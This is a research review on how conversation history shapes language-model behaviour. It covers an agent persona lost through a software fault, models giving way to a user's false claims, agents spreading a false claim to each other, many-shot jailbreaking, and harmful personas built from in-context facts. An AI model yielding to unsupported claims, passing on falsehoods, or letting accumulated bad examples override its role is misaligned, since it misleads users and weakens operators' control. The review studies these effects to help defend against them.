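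The practical problems are easier to see in the format tests, which need no judge. When the researchers asked four Claude models for one command and nothing else, the typical answer was between 1.5 and 10 times as long after a real session as after filler, depending on the model and the session. Answers were several times longer even when both the post-session and post-filler answers passed the format check. Some of the extra length could be useful detail, because a session gives the model particular files and folders to work with. But the models also broke the format more often, which matters if a program has to run the output. Models from other developers had neither problem.

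The harm seems limited to instructions that leave room for interpretation. When the required output was a single word or an exact piece of data, the coding session made no difference. The researchers dropped five of the nine candidates for the strict-format tests because Sonnet 5 nearly always got them right without help. Most of its failures on the other four were correct answers wrapped in code-block markers.

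They also found no consistent slowdown when Sonnet 4.6 started a new coding task with session text already in its context, though they tried only four tasks, three times each. The session probably helps when the model continues the same work. Three models predicted the details of the agent's next action more accurately after the real session than after text of equal length from a GPT session on another task. When failed attempts counted as zero, the advantage was smaller and statistically significant for only one of the three. The advantage also comes partly from knowing the task, but an operator who deleted the session to stop the model from naming a favourite language would lose that knowledge too.

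## An agent whose persona was dropped from its system prompt

An assigned persona can be lost altogether if its text drops out of the context, unlike the default assistant role tested in the coding sessions. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent that lost its persona this way because of a software fault. Putting the text back into the system prompt worked every time. Correcting the agent in conversation worked about a third of the time, and even then the agent usually did not identify as the persona.

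### Paul and the heartbeats

Paul was a personal agent that ran around the clock on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the chat service Discord. It used a customised version of OpenClaw, a program that connects language models to messaging apps. The software periodically sent Paul a "heartbeat", an automated prompt to check whether anything needed doing. The standard reply was HEARTBEAT_OK.

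In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent replied as if the message were for someone else. It referred to Paul in the third person and said it couldn't message the user on Discord. The user wrote back, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the next reply sounded like Paul again.

Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated automated exchanges had gradually displaced the persona. To test this, Fraile Navarro recovered the session from a backup and recreated it with the same version of the model, including the heartbeat prompt, the tool outputs and the format of the Discord messages. Some tests replayed the original conversation word for word. The persona stayed in the system prompt in all 46 tests, and the failure never appeared. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, so heartbeats alone might cause a rare lapse.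 But Fraile Navarro then found a much better explanation in the software.

### What the software left out

OpenClaw ran Paul through Claude Code and added the persona to Claude Code's own system prompt. It passed the persona with the command that started a session, but not with the commands that resumed one. Claude Code resends the whole context with every message, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains, so from the second turn onwards the model received everything Paul had said but not the persona.

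Fraile Navarro confirmed this by recording what Claude Code sent to the model in a two-turn session. The system prompt had 44,654 characters on the first turn and 27,478 on the second. The roughly 17,000 missing characters contained the persona, the heartbeat instructions and the information about the Discord channel. All 21 messages of conversation history were still there.

The same fault could affect agents other than Paul. OpenClaw's *CLI Backends*, a guide to running programs such as Claude Code from within OpenClaw, lists a default setting that sends the system prompt only on the first turn. Three months after the incident, someone else reported that resumed sessions behaved as generic Claude, and OpenClaw's developers changed the default to send the persona on every turn. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, Claude Code now reuses the system prompt from a conversation's first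 request unless the developer switches this off. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates*, lists this option among the additions of September 2026. With that default, a resumed session should keep its persona even if the program resuming it doesn't send the system prompt again.

### Sessions with and without the persona

Fraile Navarro could use the fault to remove the persona text without changing the conversation. In the main experiment, some sessions had the persona in the system prompt on every turn, and others had it only on the first, as in the incident. Each session then went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's original greeting arrived.

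A reply counted as a failure if the agent sent the heartbeat acknowledgement to a human, did not recognise that the user was writing on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else. A model from another company judged the last two kinds of failure without being shown which condition a reply came from, and its judgements agreed closely with those of a human coder.

| Persona in system prompt | Heartbeats | Treated Paul as someone else | Replied only with the acknowledgement | Any failure |
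|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 1 to 15 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| First turn only | 1 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | 7 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| First turn only | 15 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Without the persona text, 37 of 40 sessions failed. One heartbeat was enough for a session to fail, and more heartbeats did not make failure more likely, which is further evidence against gradual wear. The number of heartbeats did change how the agents failed. After one heartbeat, half of them answered the greeting with only HEARTBEAT_OK. After fifteen, none did, and the agents were more likely to explain in full sentences that the message was for Paul.

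In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a human conversation full of details about the persona, then resumed the session without the persona text. None of these 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. The two kinds of history differed in several ways, so it isn't clear whether the heartbeats did harm because they were automated or because they contained so little about Paul.

An experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) on how models keep up a persona favours the second possibility. Researchers altered the stored activations from a model's earlier turns without changing the text. The model's later answers shifted, so it must have been rebuilding its current persona partly from those activations. The results are preliminary, but they suggest why a few replies in Paul's voice could maintain the persona when a bare acknowledgement could not.

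Restoring the system-level text was more reliable than either kind of history. When Fraile Navarro put the persona back for the turn with the greeting, 10 of 10 agents answered as Paul. This shows prevention rather than recovery, because those agents had not yet had a chance to fail in front of the user. In a smaller test of recovery, five agents spoke of Paul as someone else on a turn without the persona text, and all five returned to the first person on the next turn, when the text was back. With only five conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate goes down to about 57%.

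These experiments cover one model in one software setup, and the heartbeats came in quick succession instead of hours apart. A model with weaker training on system prompts, or a persona less like a helpful assistant, might respond differently.

### Authority or missing information

The restored text may have worked so well because Paul needed an instruction with the operator's authority. Or it may have only supplied information that the model lacked, in which case it might have worked just as well in a message from the user.

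Authority isn't always necessary, since the human conversations sustained the Paul persona without any persona in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, a guide for developers who build agents on Claude Code, also suggests that placement has a small effect. It says that instructions in a user message carry "marginally less weight" than the same text in the system prompt. That remark is about details such as the working directory and isn't backed by measurements, but a marginal difference in weight seems unlikely to explain a jump from 0 failures in 20 sessions to 37 in 40.

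Fraile Navarro puts less emphasis on missing information, because the conversation history still contained plenty about Paul. On this view, the model still represented the persona but no longer enacted it, and the system prompt determined which of the available identities the model would speak as. The distinction between representing and enacting a persona is useful, but the history contained only what had come up in conversation, not the full description. More importantly, it may not have made it clear enough that the model *was* Paul.

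The rest of the system prompt matters too. The same guide advises developers to write their own system prompt for an agent with a different identity, because Claude Code's standard prompt is for a coding agent. OpenClaw had instead added the Paul persona to the standard prompt. When the addition disappeared, the model had some 27,000 characters of instructions for Claude Code, followed by messages to and from somebody called Paul. Given that context, it was fairly sensible for the model to conclude that Paul was another party. The context would also explain why the agents reverted to the default identity of Claude, an AI assistant.

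This makes it hard to tell whether the restored text worked because it filled a gap or because it had enough authority to compete with the Claude Code prompt beside it. Fraile Navarro left out the explicit note that the agent was running on Discord, and the restored prompt still recovered the agent's behaviour in all 10 sessions, so that note was not essential.

The distance between the persona and the question mattered little, since even 15 heartbeats in between caused no failures when the persona was in the system prompt on every turn. Repetition alone also seems unlikely to explain such a large effect. Leins and colleagues found that re-injecting a persona description that was already in the system prompt worked only modestly better than a short reminder.

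A direct test would put the missing text, word for word, into a user message and keep only Claude Code's own text in the system prompt. The result would favour information as the explanation if nearly every agent answered as Paul, and authority if most still treated Paul as someone else. It would also help to try the single sentence "You are Paul" in each position, and to add 17,000 characters of unrelated text to the system prompt as a control. Fraile Navarro ran none of these tests, so the results support restoring a lost persona in the system prompt but don't show that it has to go there.

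### "Who am I talking to right now?"

In the original incident, the user seemed to fix the problem with one remark about Discord. Fraile Navarro sent the same correction to the 37 agents that had failed in the main experiment, and only 13 went back to talking normally (35%, 95% CI 22% to 51%). The most common response was to treat the correction as part of someone else's conversation too. One agent called it "a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me".

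Comparing the user's remark with the restored system prompt is not quite a fair test of reminders, because the remark corrected a mistake about the channel and didn't mention the agent's name, character or rules. A reminder such as "You are Paul, my personal agent" might have worked better.

The agents that did resume normal conversation had still lost their persona, though this was harder to notice. In a further experiment, Fraile Navarro repeated the heartbeats without the persona text and removed the name "Paul" from the greeting. All 10 agents replied without treating Paul as someone else, so a user would have had no reason to suspect anything. When asked directly who they were, all 10 said they were Claude. This showed that the name in the original greeting had revealed the change of identity without causing it.

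Fraile Navarro then asked 18 agents that had apparently recovered after the user's correction, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona text throughout. If the rates from the two experiments can be combined, the correction got the agent both to talk normally and to identify as Paul in only about one in fifty failed sessions.

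These counts depend on how one classifies an answer that names both Paul and Claude. All 17 controls mentioned the underlying model, as in "Paul", with "Opus 4.5 under the hood". Four of the 18 corrected agents also gave both names, but with Claude as the speaker and Paul as the name of the bot. Thirteen identified simply as Claude. Under scoring rules that Fraile Navarro had fixed in advance, three AI coders counted between 6 and 17 of the controls as Paul. The judge chosen beforehand counted 15 of the controls as Paul and none of the corrected agents.

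Fraile Navarro therefore wrote a new rule, based on which identity the answer claimed as "I", and all three coders then agreed on every answer. The conclusion doesn't depend on this rule, which deserves some suspicion because Fraile Navarro wrote it after seeing the data. Each coder had already found a clear difference between the two groups under the original rules.

The corrected agents were running on Claude, so they were not being dishonest. But the controls show that an agent can disclose this and still speak as Paul, so the clean baseline is an answer as Paul, whether or not it also names the model. By that standard, 17 of the 18 had not recovered. Fraile Navarro worries most about settings such as healthcare, where a patient may have come to trust a particular agent over months and would want to know if something else had started answering.

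The identity question measures only how an agent describes itself. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that a model could go on describing its role correctly while showing less of it in conversation. Paul's case is the reverse, with normal conversation and a changed self-description, so neither measure can replace the other. Fraile Navarro judged the human conversations, which seemed to preserve Paul so well, by whether the agent treated Paul as someone else, and introduced the identity question only in a later follow-up. Some of those 20 agents might also have said they were Claude if asked.

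Asking the agent about a rule that appeared in the persona text but not in the conversation would be just as useful, because it would show whether the change affected more than the name. An agent without the text could answer correctly only by luck, however much it sounded like Paul.

The user of a deployed agent would have had even less evidence of what went wrong. OpenClaw's delivery software at the time removed heartbeat acknowledgements from the beginning and end of each reply, and sent nothing if no other text remained. Of the 37 failed replies in the main experiment, 9 would not have been sent. The other 28 would have arrived, but 19 of them would have lost the HEARTBEAT_OK at the end, which showed that the agent had mistaken a person's greeting for another automated check.

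## Asking a model to disregard a user's false claims

Paul's user tried to fix the agent by adding a message, but the context that had misled the agent stayed in place. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this kind of repair on factual questions. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer and then took it back, and the model answered the question again. Deleting the false claim removed its effect completely. Asking the model to ignore the claim usually weakened the effect but seldom removed all of it.

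### Three rounds of insistence

Shnaidman took 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. Before any model was tested, Shnaidman picked a wrong option at random for each question. Over three messages, with the model answering in between, the user said that this option might be the answer, then that they were pretty sure, and finally that it was definitely correct. In the simplest repair, the user's last message asked the model to reset the conversation, ignore the earlier preference completely and answer from factual knowledge only.

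Shnaidman ran two tests on each of seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, giving 14 pairs of model and test. The system prompt told every model that it was "a careful, independent assistant" and should use only factual knowledge. A model that adopted the user's false answer therefore departed from its assigned role as well as getting a fact wrong.

Instead of collecting written answers, Shnaidman calculated how likely the model was to give each option letter next. This avoids random variation between runs and picks up shifts too small to change the answer. The main measure is the hysteresis gap, named after the term in physics for an effect that outlasts its cause:

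hysteresis gap = probability of the user's wrong answer after the repair − its probability in the clean baseline

Without pressure, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the wrong option on TruthfulQA an average probability of 0.166. This rose to 0.897 after the third message and fell to 0.665 after the reset request, leaving a gap of 0.665 − 0.166 = 0.499. The table gives this gap for every pair.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
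|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.499 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.011 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.272 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.247 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.058 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.481 | 0.734 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.009 | 0.274 |

Averaged over all 14 pairs, the wrong option's probability rose from 0.10 to about 0.85 under pressure, and the reset request brought it down to 0.40, undoing about 60% of the increase. The smallest models recovered least, but Qwen2.5 14B did no better than the 7B version. On MMLU-Pro, the probability stayed well above its starting value for every model. The models were right much less often on that test to begin with, so they may have had a weaker initial preference for the correct option to offset the user's claim.

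### Which repairs restored the baseline

Shnaidman compared the reset request with several other repairs and counted how many of the 14 pairs each one fully restored.

| Repair | What the model read before answering | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Reset request | Full history, then a request to ignore it | 2 |
| Retraction | Full history, then "I was wrong earlier" | 2 |
| System-level reset | Full history, with a warning about it in the system prompt | 2 |
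| Self-check | Full history, then an instruction to verify the answer internally | 3 |
| Neutral summary | A short summary that doesn't name the user's answer | 11 |
| Rebuilt task state | The question, with a note that user claims are excluded | 12 |
| Context removal | The question without the history | 14 |

Behaviour counted as "restored" only if, averaged over the 500 questions, the gap was within 0.025 of zero, accuracy was at most one percentage point below the baseline, and the correct answer's probability was at most 0.025 below its baseline. Two further conditions limited how much less certain the model could be overall, because a repair might otherwise pass by spreading the probability over all the options.

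A pair could fail this test even after a very large improvement. On TruthfulQA, the reset request cut the wrong option's probability for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.926 to 0.107, against a baseline of 0.096. That undid about 99% of the increase, but the pair still failed because accuracy was 66.6% instead of 70.0%. Mistral 7B on TruthfulQA also failed, with about two-thirds of the increase undone. A reset request therefore rarely brings a model all the way back, but the count of 2 of 14 leaves out partial recoveries like these. Shnaidman doesn't give the gaps for the retraction, the system-level reset or the self-check, so these may also have helped more than their counts suggest.

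The count of two for the reset request itself looks slightly too high. Only three pairs passed even a looser test, and only one of them, Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA, had a gap within 0.025 of zero. The other pair counted probably involved Llama 3.1 8B, whose gap of −0.058 means the request pushed the wrong option below its baseline probability.

Context removal restored all 14 pairs, but in one version the resulting prompt was identical to the clean baseline prompt, so the score could hardly have differed under this scoring method. Shnaidman treats this version as an upper bound. A more informative version deleted the history but kept a reset request, and it also restored all 14. The ordinary reset request had almost the same wording but kept the history, and it restored 2, so the history must explain the difference.

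The user's claim could not have caused the few failures with the summary and the rebuilt task state, because neither text indicated which option the user had favoured. The new wording probably changed the model's answers enough to fail a strict test.

The tests also gave two of the weaker repairs less chance to work than their names imply. The self-check told the model to return only a letter, and the scoring used the very next token, so the model could not write out any checking. The system-level warning came at the start of the context, before the user's claims, and the two Gemma models don't accept a separate system message, so for them it went into the user's final message. Shnaidman did not test a system message placed after the user's claims, which is where an operator might now put one.

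### Deleting the claims one at a time

For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman deleted the user's pressuring messages in stages and kept the final reset request. The average gap was 0.462 with the full history and 0.408 without the most insistent message. With only the mildest message left, in which the user said the option might be right, the gap was still 0.278, or 60% of its original size. It fell to 0.001 once no pressure remained. An operator who deletes only the most insistent message should therefore expect a modest improvement.

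The same was true of agents scheduling a meeting in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026). Some agents falsely told the others that a participant would be travelling all week. When the researchers questioned agents that had accepted this claim, with the complete conversation in context, 58% of the answers were false. That share fell to 50% when they removed the single most important message, and to 2% when they removed all the messages that a scoring method had picked out as supporting the claim. When they removed the same number of messages at random, it was 41%.

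Deleting every message in which the user makes the claim may not be enough, because later replies can repeat it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants the model to forget the sentence "I live in Paris". If the model has since written an answer that depends on the user's location, the information survives in that answer. The researchers conclude that one must also delete every message the model wrote with the original sentence in its context. For Inès, the French tutor, deleting the student's request for English would leave twenty English answers in the conversation.

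### Length, mention and insistence

The length of the conversation doesn't explain the gap, which was −0.007 after a neutral conversation with the same number of turns. The option's letter doesn't explain it either. When Shnaidman shuffled the letters for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model chose the old letter about as often as chance would predict, but more than half the time it still chose the text the user had argued for.

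Part of the effect comes from the model just reading the wrong answer. Shnaidman replaced the pressure with one sentence about the same option, followed by a scripted promise by the assistant to answer from facts.

| Earlier context | Gap after the reset request |
|---|---|
| No mention | −0.002 |
| Another user's claim, quoted with a warning that it isn't evidence | 0.046 |
| A statement that the option is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
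| A neutral remark that some people mention the option | 0.165 |
| Three rounds of user pressure | 0.303 |

Shnaidman correctly concludes that mentioning an option cannot by itself explain the whole gap, but one neutral mention produced more than half of it. Even a sentence rejecting the option made that option more likely. This supports Anthropic's advice to state what should happen now instead of describing what to ignore.

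Who makes the claim may matter little. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), repeating "The answer is X" without attributing it to anyone led to harmful changes of answer in 66.5% of trials, compared with 10.3% when the researchers just asked again. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told newer commercial models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, so the models seem to have given an unsupported claim too much weight as evidence, rather than agreeing just to please the user.

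Shnaidman's design doesn't separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of the model's own earlier replies, which are also in the history. Many of those replies must have endorsed the wrong answer, and the model may have kept endorsing it to stay consistent. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) support this possibility in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, where they found that models, including GPT-5.2, carried errors from their earlier answers into later ones. In one case, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the model kept a setting that made sense only for the old method. Without its earlier answer in context, it wrote correct code.

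Separating the causes would require two more versions of Shnaidman's experiment. One would keep the user's claims but replace the model's replies with correct ones, and the other would keep the replies but make the user's messages neutral. The language school would then know whether to rewrite Inès's lapses or delete the student's requests.

### Supplying trusted evidence

Shnaidman left the whole history in place, but added a block labelled "Trusted evidence" to the reset request and told the model to use it. Over the 14 pairs, average accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%, and the share of answers that followed the user's claim fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. A model can therefore overcome a false claim that is still in its context.

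But the evidence came from the test's own reference material or its correct answers, so this repair gave the model much of what it needed to know. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro reached 90%, but the same models averaged only about 37% on those questions without pressure, so the repair did more than restore the baseline. The reminder in *ContextEcho* also raised scores well past the baseline, and its text came close to stating the answer.

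The content of the evidence seems to matter more than its label. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied questions that models got wrong without any pressure and got wrong again when asked to reconsider. Across four models, a retrieved sentence that included the correct answer repaired 67 to 76% of these errors, while one that lacked it repaired at most 16%. Tran also tried removing the context by starting a new chat, which repaired none of 81 such errors from Qwen2.5 7B. Removing context can only return a model to its baseline, so it doesn't help when the baseline is wrong.

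### Larger and newer models

Shnaidman's seven models all date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. Newer models still give in to false claims. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had a model play a mistaken user who argues for up to 25 turns. On questions with a false premise, GPT-5.6 Terra eventually asserted the premise in 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 74%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 92% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 97%. These figures include a few cases in which the model never stated the correct position. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the right answer when the model gave in, so the model had the knowledge a repair would need. But each conversation ended once the model gave in, and the user never withdrew the claim.

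Pressure from a user doesn't always work on stronger models. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a user insisted on a wrong value for four turns, while the model had source material it could use to work out the right one. The frontier models resisted, but an 8-billion-parameter model gave in. Shnaidman's models had no such material to check.

Tests of simple corrections on larger models suggest that the problem doesn't disappear with size. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave nine open models of up to 70 billion parameters texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of the models, the withdrawn statement still made Thursday more likely. The odds of Thursday against Monday were about 2 to 10 times higher than with a text in which a dinner was on Thursday. A model can show this effect and still answer "Monday" every time,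 so it is a much weaker failure than following a false claim.

Ding's explanation is that a model computes its internal representation of a word when it reads the word, and a later correction cannot change that representation. The correction affects only what the model computes afterwards, and the old representation remains available. Appending a correction is therefore a weaker intervention than removing the original text. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found the same partial effect in all eight models it tested. Statements had less influence once a later one replaced them, but still had some. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) found that old values interfered with recalling the latest one in all 39 models they tested, the largest of which had 2.5 trillion parameters.

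Telling a model to disregard something can also fail when no user is arguing. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), models graded answers after seeing an earlier score, which the researchers had in fact chosen at random. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that the grades moved towards such scores, and that an instruction to disregard them did not remove the effect.

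The best evidence on the other side comes from *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. A user made an ambiguous request and later clarified it, and the researchers scored the final answer for traces of the abandoned interpretation. In a small experiment, they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request. This contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero, even though the old text stayed in the context. The success rate rose from 17.5% to only 27.5%, and Lin and colleagues do not regard the instruction as a general solution. Their instruction could also direct the model to a clear statement of what the user wanted, which Shnaidman's reset request could not do because it concerned a question of fact.

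Lin and colleagues also found that replacing the raw history with a summary raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.228, although the tasks succeeded slightly more often. Shnaidman's summary was a fixed text that left out the user's answer. But a model that summarises its own conversation, as coding agents do when they compact a session, can carry the mistake over and leave out that it was in doubt.

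### From facts to roles

A request to ignore the user contains almost no information about how to behave. A role reminder such as "You are Inès, and you reply in simple French" provides that information, and in that respect it is more like the trusted evidence than the reset request. Shnaidman's results are therefore a better guide to instructions like "disregard the above" than to reminders that state the role. Leins and colleagues' results with drifting students fit this reading, since instructions naming specific behaviours helped the students far more than a general reminder to stay in character.

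The system-level reset is the closest of these repairs to a role reminder, because it repeated that the model was a careful, independent assistant and added a warning about the user. It restored only 2 of 14 pairs. However, a model told to be careful still has to work out which of four options is true, while one told to speak French has little to work out. A one-letter answer also can't show whether a character's tone or habits have come back.

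Context removal carries over most directly to the default assistant, because its role, like the models' factual knowledge, is in the weights. Inès's role as a tutor comes from the system prompt, so the operator has to keep that prompt while deleting the rest of the context. The result also depends on how well the model played Inès at the start, since a new conversation brings back any faults it had then.

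Training models to resist users could make reminders less effective. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time, counting both right and wrong suggestions. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was therefore harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. If roles work the same way, a tutor that resists a student's requests for English may also be less likely to follow a reminder placed in the student's message.

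## One reminder against many examples in the context

Shnaidman's simulated user made a false claim three times, but a long session can contain dozens of examples of the behaviour a reminder is meant to stop, such as Inès's twenty answers in English. Whether a one-sentence reminder can outweigh them depends on how quickly the influence of examples grows with their number. Researchers have measured that growth fairly well but have hardly tested how a reminder affects it.

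### Why a model continues a pattern

If a model reads several English words, each followed by its French translation, it will probably translate the next one too. This is called in-context learning, and it happens without any change to the model's weights. According to *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2026), models that do this rely on both their prior knowledge and the examples. The same ability makes a model continue a run of bad answers, because those answers also form a pattern in the text.

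Anil, Durmus and colleagues found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that examples of undesirable behaviour became more effective as a power law of their number, up to hundreds of examples. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, according to Anthropic's summary of that work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Larger models often needed fewer bad examples, as we'd expect if the cause is in-context learning, which larger models tend to do better.

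### Starting odds and accumulating evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn the idea that context is evidence about a character into a formula:

log-odds of the behaviour = b + γN^(1−α)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the behaviour. They are zero at 50% and negative below it. N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds with no examples, and γ sets the weight of the examples. In a simple application of Bayes' rule, every example would add the same amount. The exponent, with α between 0 and 1, makes each example add less than the one before, which is consistent with the power laws that earlier studies found.

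To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted a personality, such as a narcissist's, and measured how likely its next answer was to fit too. With more answers, the probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. Steering the model's activations towards or away from the personality moved the whole curve, as if it added a constant to b. Very strong steering broke this pattern and pushed the answers towards chance.

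The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. S-shaped curves are easy to fit with four adjustable numbers, so this correlation doesn't establish that the model holds beliefs about who it is. But an operator would want to know how many examples it takes for the behaviour to become more likely than not. The formula also predicted this number well, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was only a few.

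### What a reminder might change

Bigelow and colleagues did not test reminders. Suppose that a reminder works like steering and changes only the starting value. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Let L be the log-odds that Inès replies in English, with

L = b + gN^0.5

where b = −4 and g = 1. L reaches zero when the square root of N is 4, so her behaviour tips at 16 English answers. A reminder that moves b to −6 delays this to 36. If the reminder instead leaves b alone and halves g, the tipping point is 64.

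| | No examples | 16 examples | 36 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 1.8% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Reminder moves b to −6 | 0.2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Reminder halves g | 1.8% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

With a lower b, the model starts more firmly in its role, but each English answer influences it as much as before. The reminder "You are Inès, a French tutor" might lower b. With a lower g, the model treats each English answer as weaker evidence of how Inès behaves. A message explaining that those answers were mistakes might lower g, and Shnaidman's request to ignore the history had a similar purpose.

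Either reminder only delays the change, because enough examples will outweigh any fixed starting value as long as g is above zero. Anthropic found the same kind of delay when it fine-tuned a model to refuse requests that followed many bad examples. It took more examples to produce harmful answers, but they eventually appeared.

Removing context lowers N instead. Because later examples add less, deleting some of them removes less of the effect than their number suggests. With 64 English answers and no reminder, the school would have to delete 48 to get back to even odds. Shnaidman's staged deletions fit this pattern, although the deleted messages also differed in strength. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found that changing the model and cleaning up its input each helped somewhat against many bad examples, and that combining them helped much more.

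### An experiment to tell the two effects apart

A test with 16 examples could not distinguish the two reminders in the table, because the model replies in English 12% of the time with either one. The school would have to vary the number of English answers from zero to well past the tipping point, asking the same question each time with and without the reminder. The reminder should always be next to the question, so that its distance from the answer stays the same.

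The useful measure is the difference in log-odds between the two conditions. If the reminder changes b, the difference is the same for any number of examples (2 in this case). If it changes g, the difference is 0 with no examples, 2 with 16 and 4 with 64. If the difference shrank as examples accumulated, that would mean the reminder itself loses influence, which neither version of the formula allows. Percentages could be misleading, because the same shift of 2 in log-odds takes the model from 50% to 12% at one point and from 98% to 88% at another.

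Estimating the two parameters separately seems feasible. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) studies how models infer a hidden structure from a sequence, using nearly the same formula with separate values for the starting point and the strength of the evidence. The school would also need a placebo reminder like those in *ContextEcho*.

A constant difference would not show why the reminder worked. The reminder might have changed the model's starting assumption about its role or served as one strong piece of evidence, and either would add a constant to the log-odds. The formula also assumes that all the examples support the same behaviour. But if the reminder gets Inès to answer in French, that answer becomes an example in favour of the role, so a recovery could partly sustain itself.

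### Personas built from harmless facts

Examples can also replace the default assistant with another character, even if none of them shows bad behaviour. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B example answers that stated ordinary biographical facts about Hitler in the first person. After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and the increase with the number of facts fitted Bigelow and colleagues' formula. A judge also rated the model's alignment on unrelated questions from 0 to 100, and the score fell from about 92 to 53. Three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had essentially no effect even with 90 examples. The facts may have to describe a character that the model learned well in training.

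*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 44 characters with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. With 32 facts, the model identified as the harmful characters 93% of the time, and its average alignment score fell from 100 to 11. It identified as benign characters such as Marie Curie even more often, at 97%, but its score was still 90. So whether the answers became harmful depended on which character the model took on, not only on whether it left the assistant role.

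The effect may be role-play. In the discussion of their post, Berczi and colleagues agree with a commenter that it largely is, and that models often recognise that the user wants them to adopt a persona. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report supporting evidence in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They repeated the biographical-facts method with 15 historical personas and used the model's activations to distinguish statements it represents as true from those it represents as false. The model's answers changed to suit the persona, but its internal representation of what was true changed little. If the model has inferred an unspoken request to play a part, a reminder that no one asked for this might work well, because it would correct the inference directly. None of these experiments tested such a reminder.

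Berczi and colleagues came closest to a reminder when they added example answers typical of the normal assistant, for instance that an AI has no birthplace. These slowed the move to the Hitler persona. They also tried such answers on versions of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the facts. The answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two rounds of training, but only 14% after five. The first four to eight answers sometimes strengthened the persona. They suggest that the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and brought out the persona before the content could counteract it.

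Format mattered even more in a model trained to adopt the persona only when the text carried certain tags. Assistant answers with the tags reduced the rate at which it identified as Hitler from 60% to zero, while similar answers without the tags raised it to 72%. Training had changed these models' weights, so the figures don't measure how often a model recovers from a persona that comes only from the context. Still, they suggest that a reminder in one format may not affect behaviour that the model associates with another. For example, if Inès slips into English only in written exercises, a reminder during ordinary conversation might not stop her doing so in the next exercise.

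### Before the examples or after them

The position of the facts matters too. Gautam and colleagues put them either before or after the question. When the facts came after, the persona persisted through every kind of consistency training they tried, including methods that had eliminated it when the facts came first. Text nearest the answer may influence it more, even after this training, and a reminder placed there might also have more influence.

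There is very little direct evidence on where to put a reminder when the context is full of examples that contradict it. The clearest comparison is in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which put a system prompt before or after a series of answers that broke it. As the number of bad answers grew, Gemma 3 12B followed the prompt much better when it came after them, just before the model's new answer. The test used a whole system prompt, sometimes with its own examples, so a one-sentence role reminder might do less. The model also tended to reveal the prompt's text when the prompt came last.

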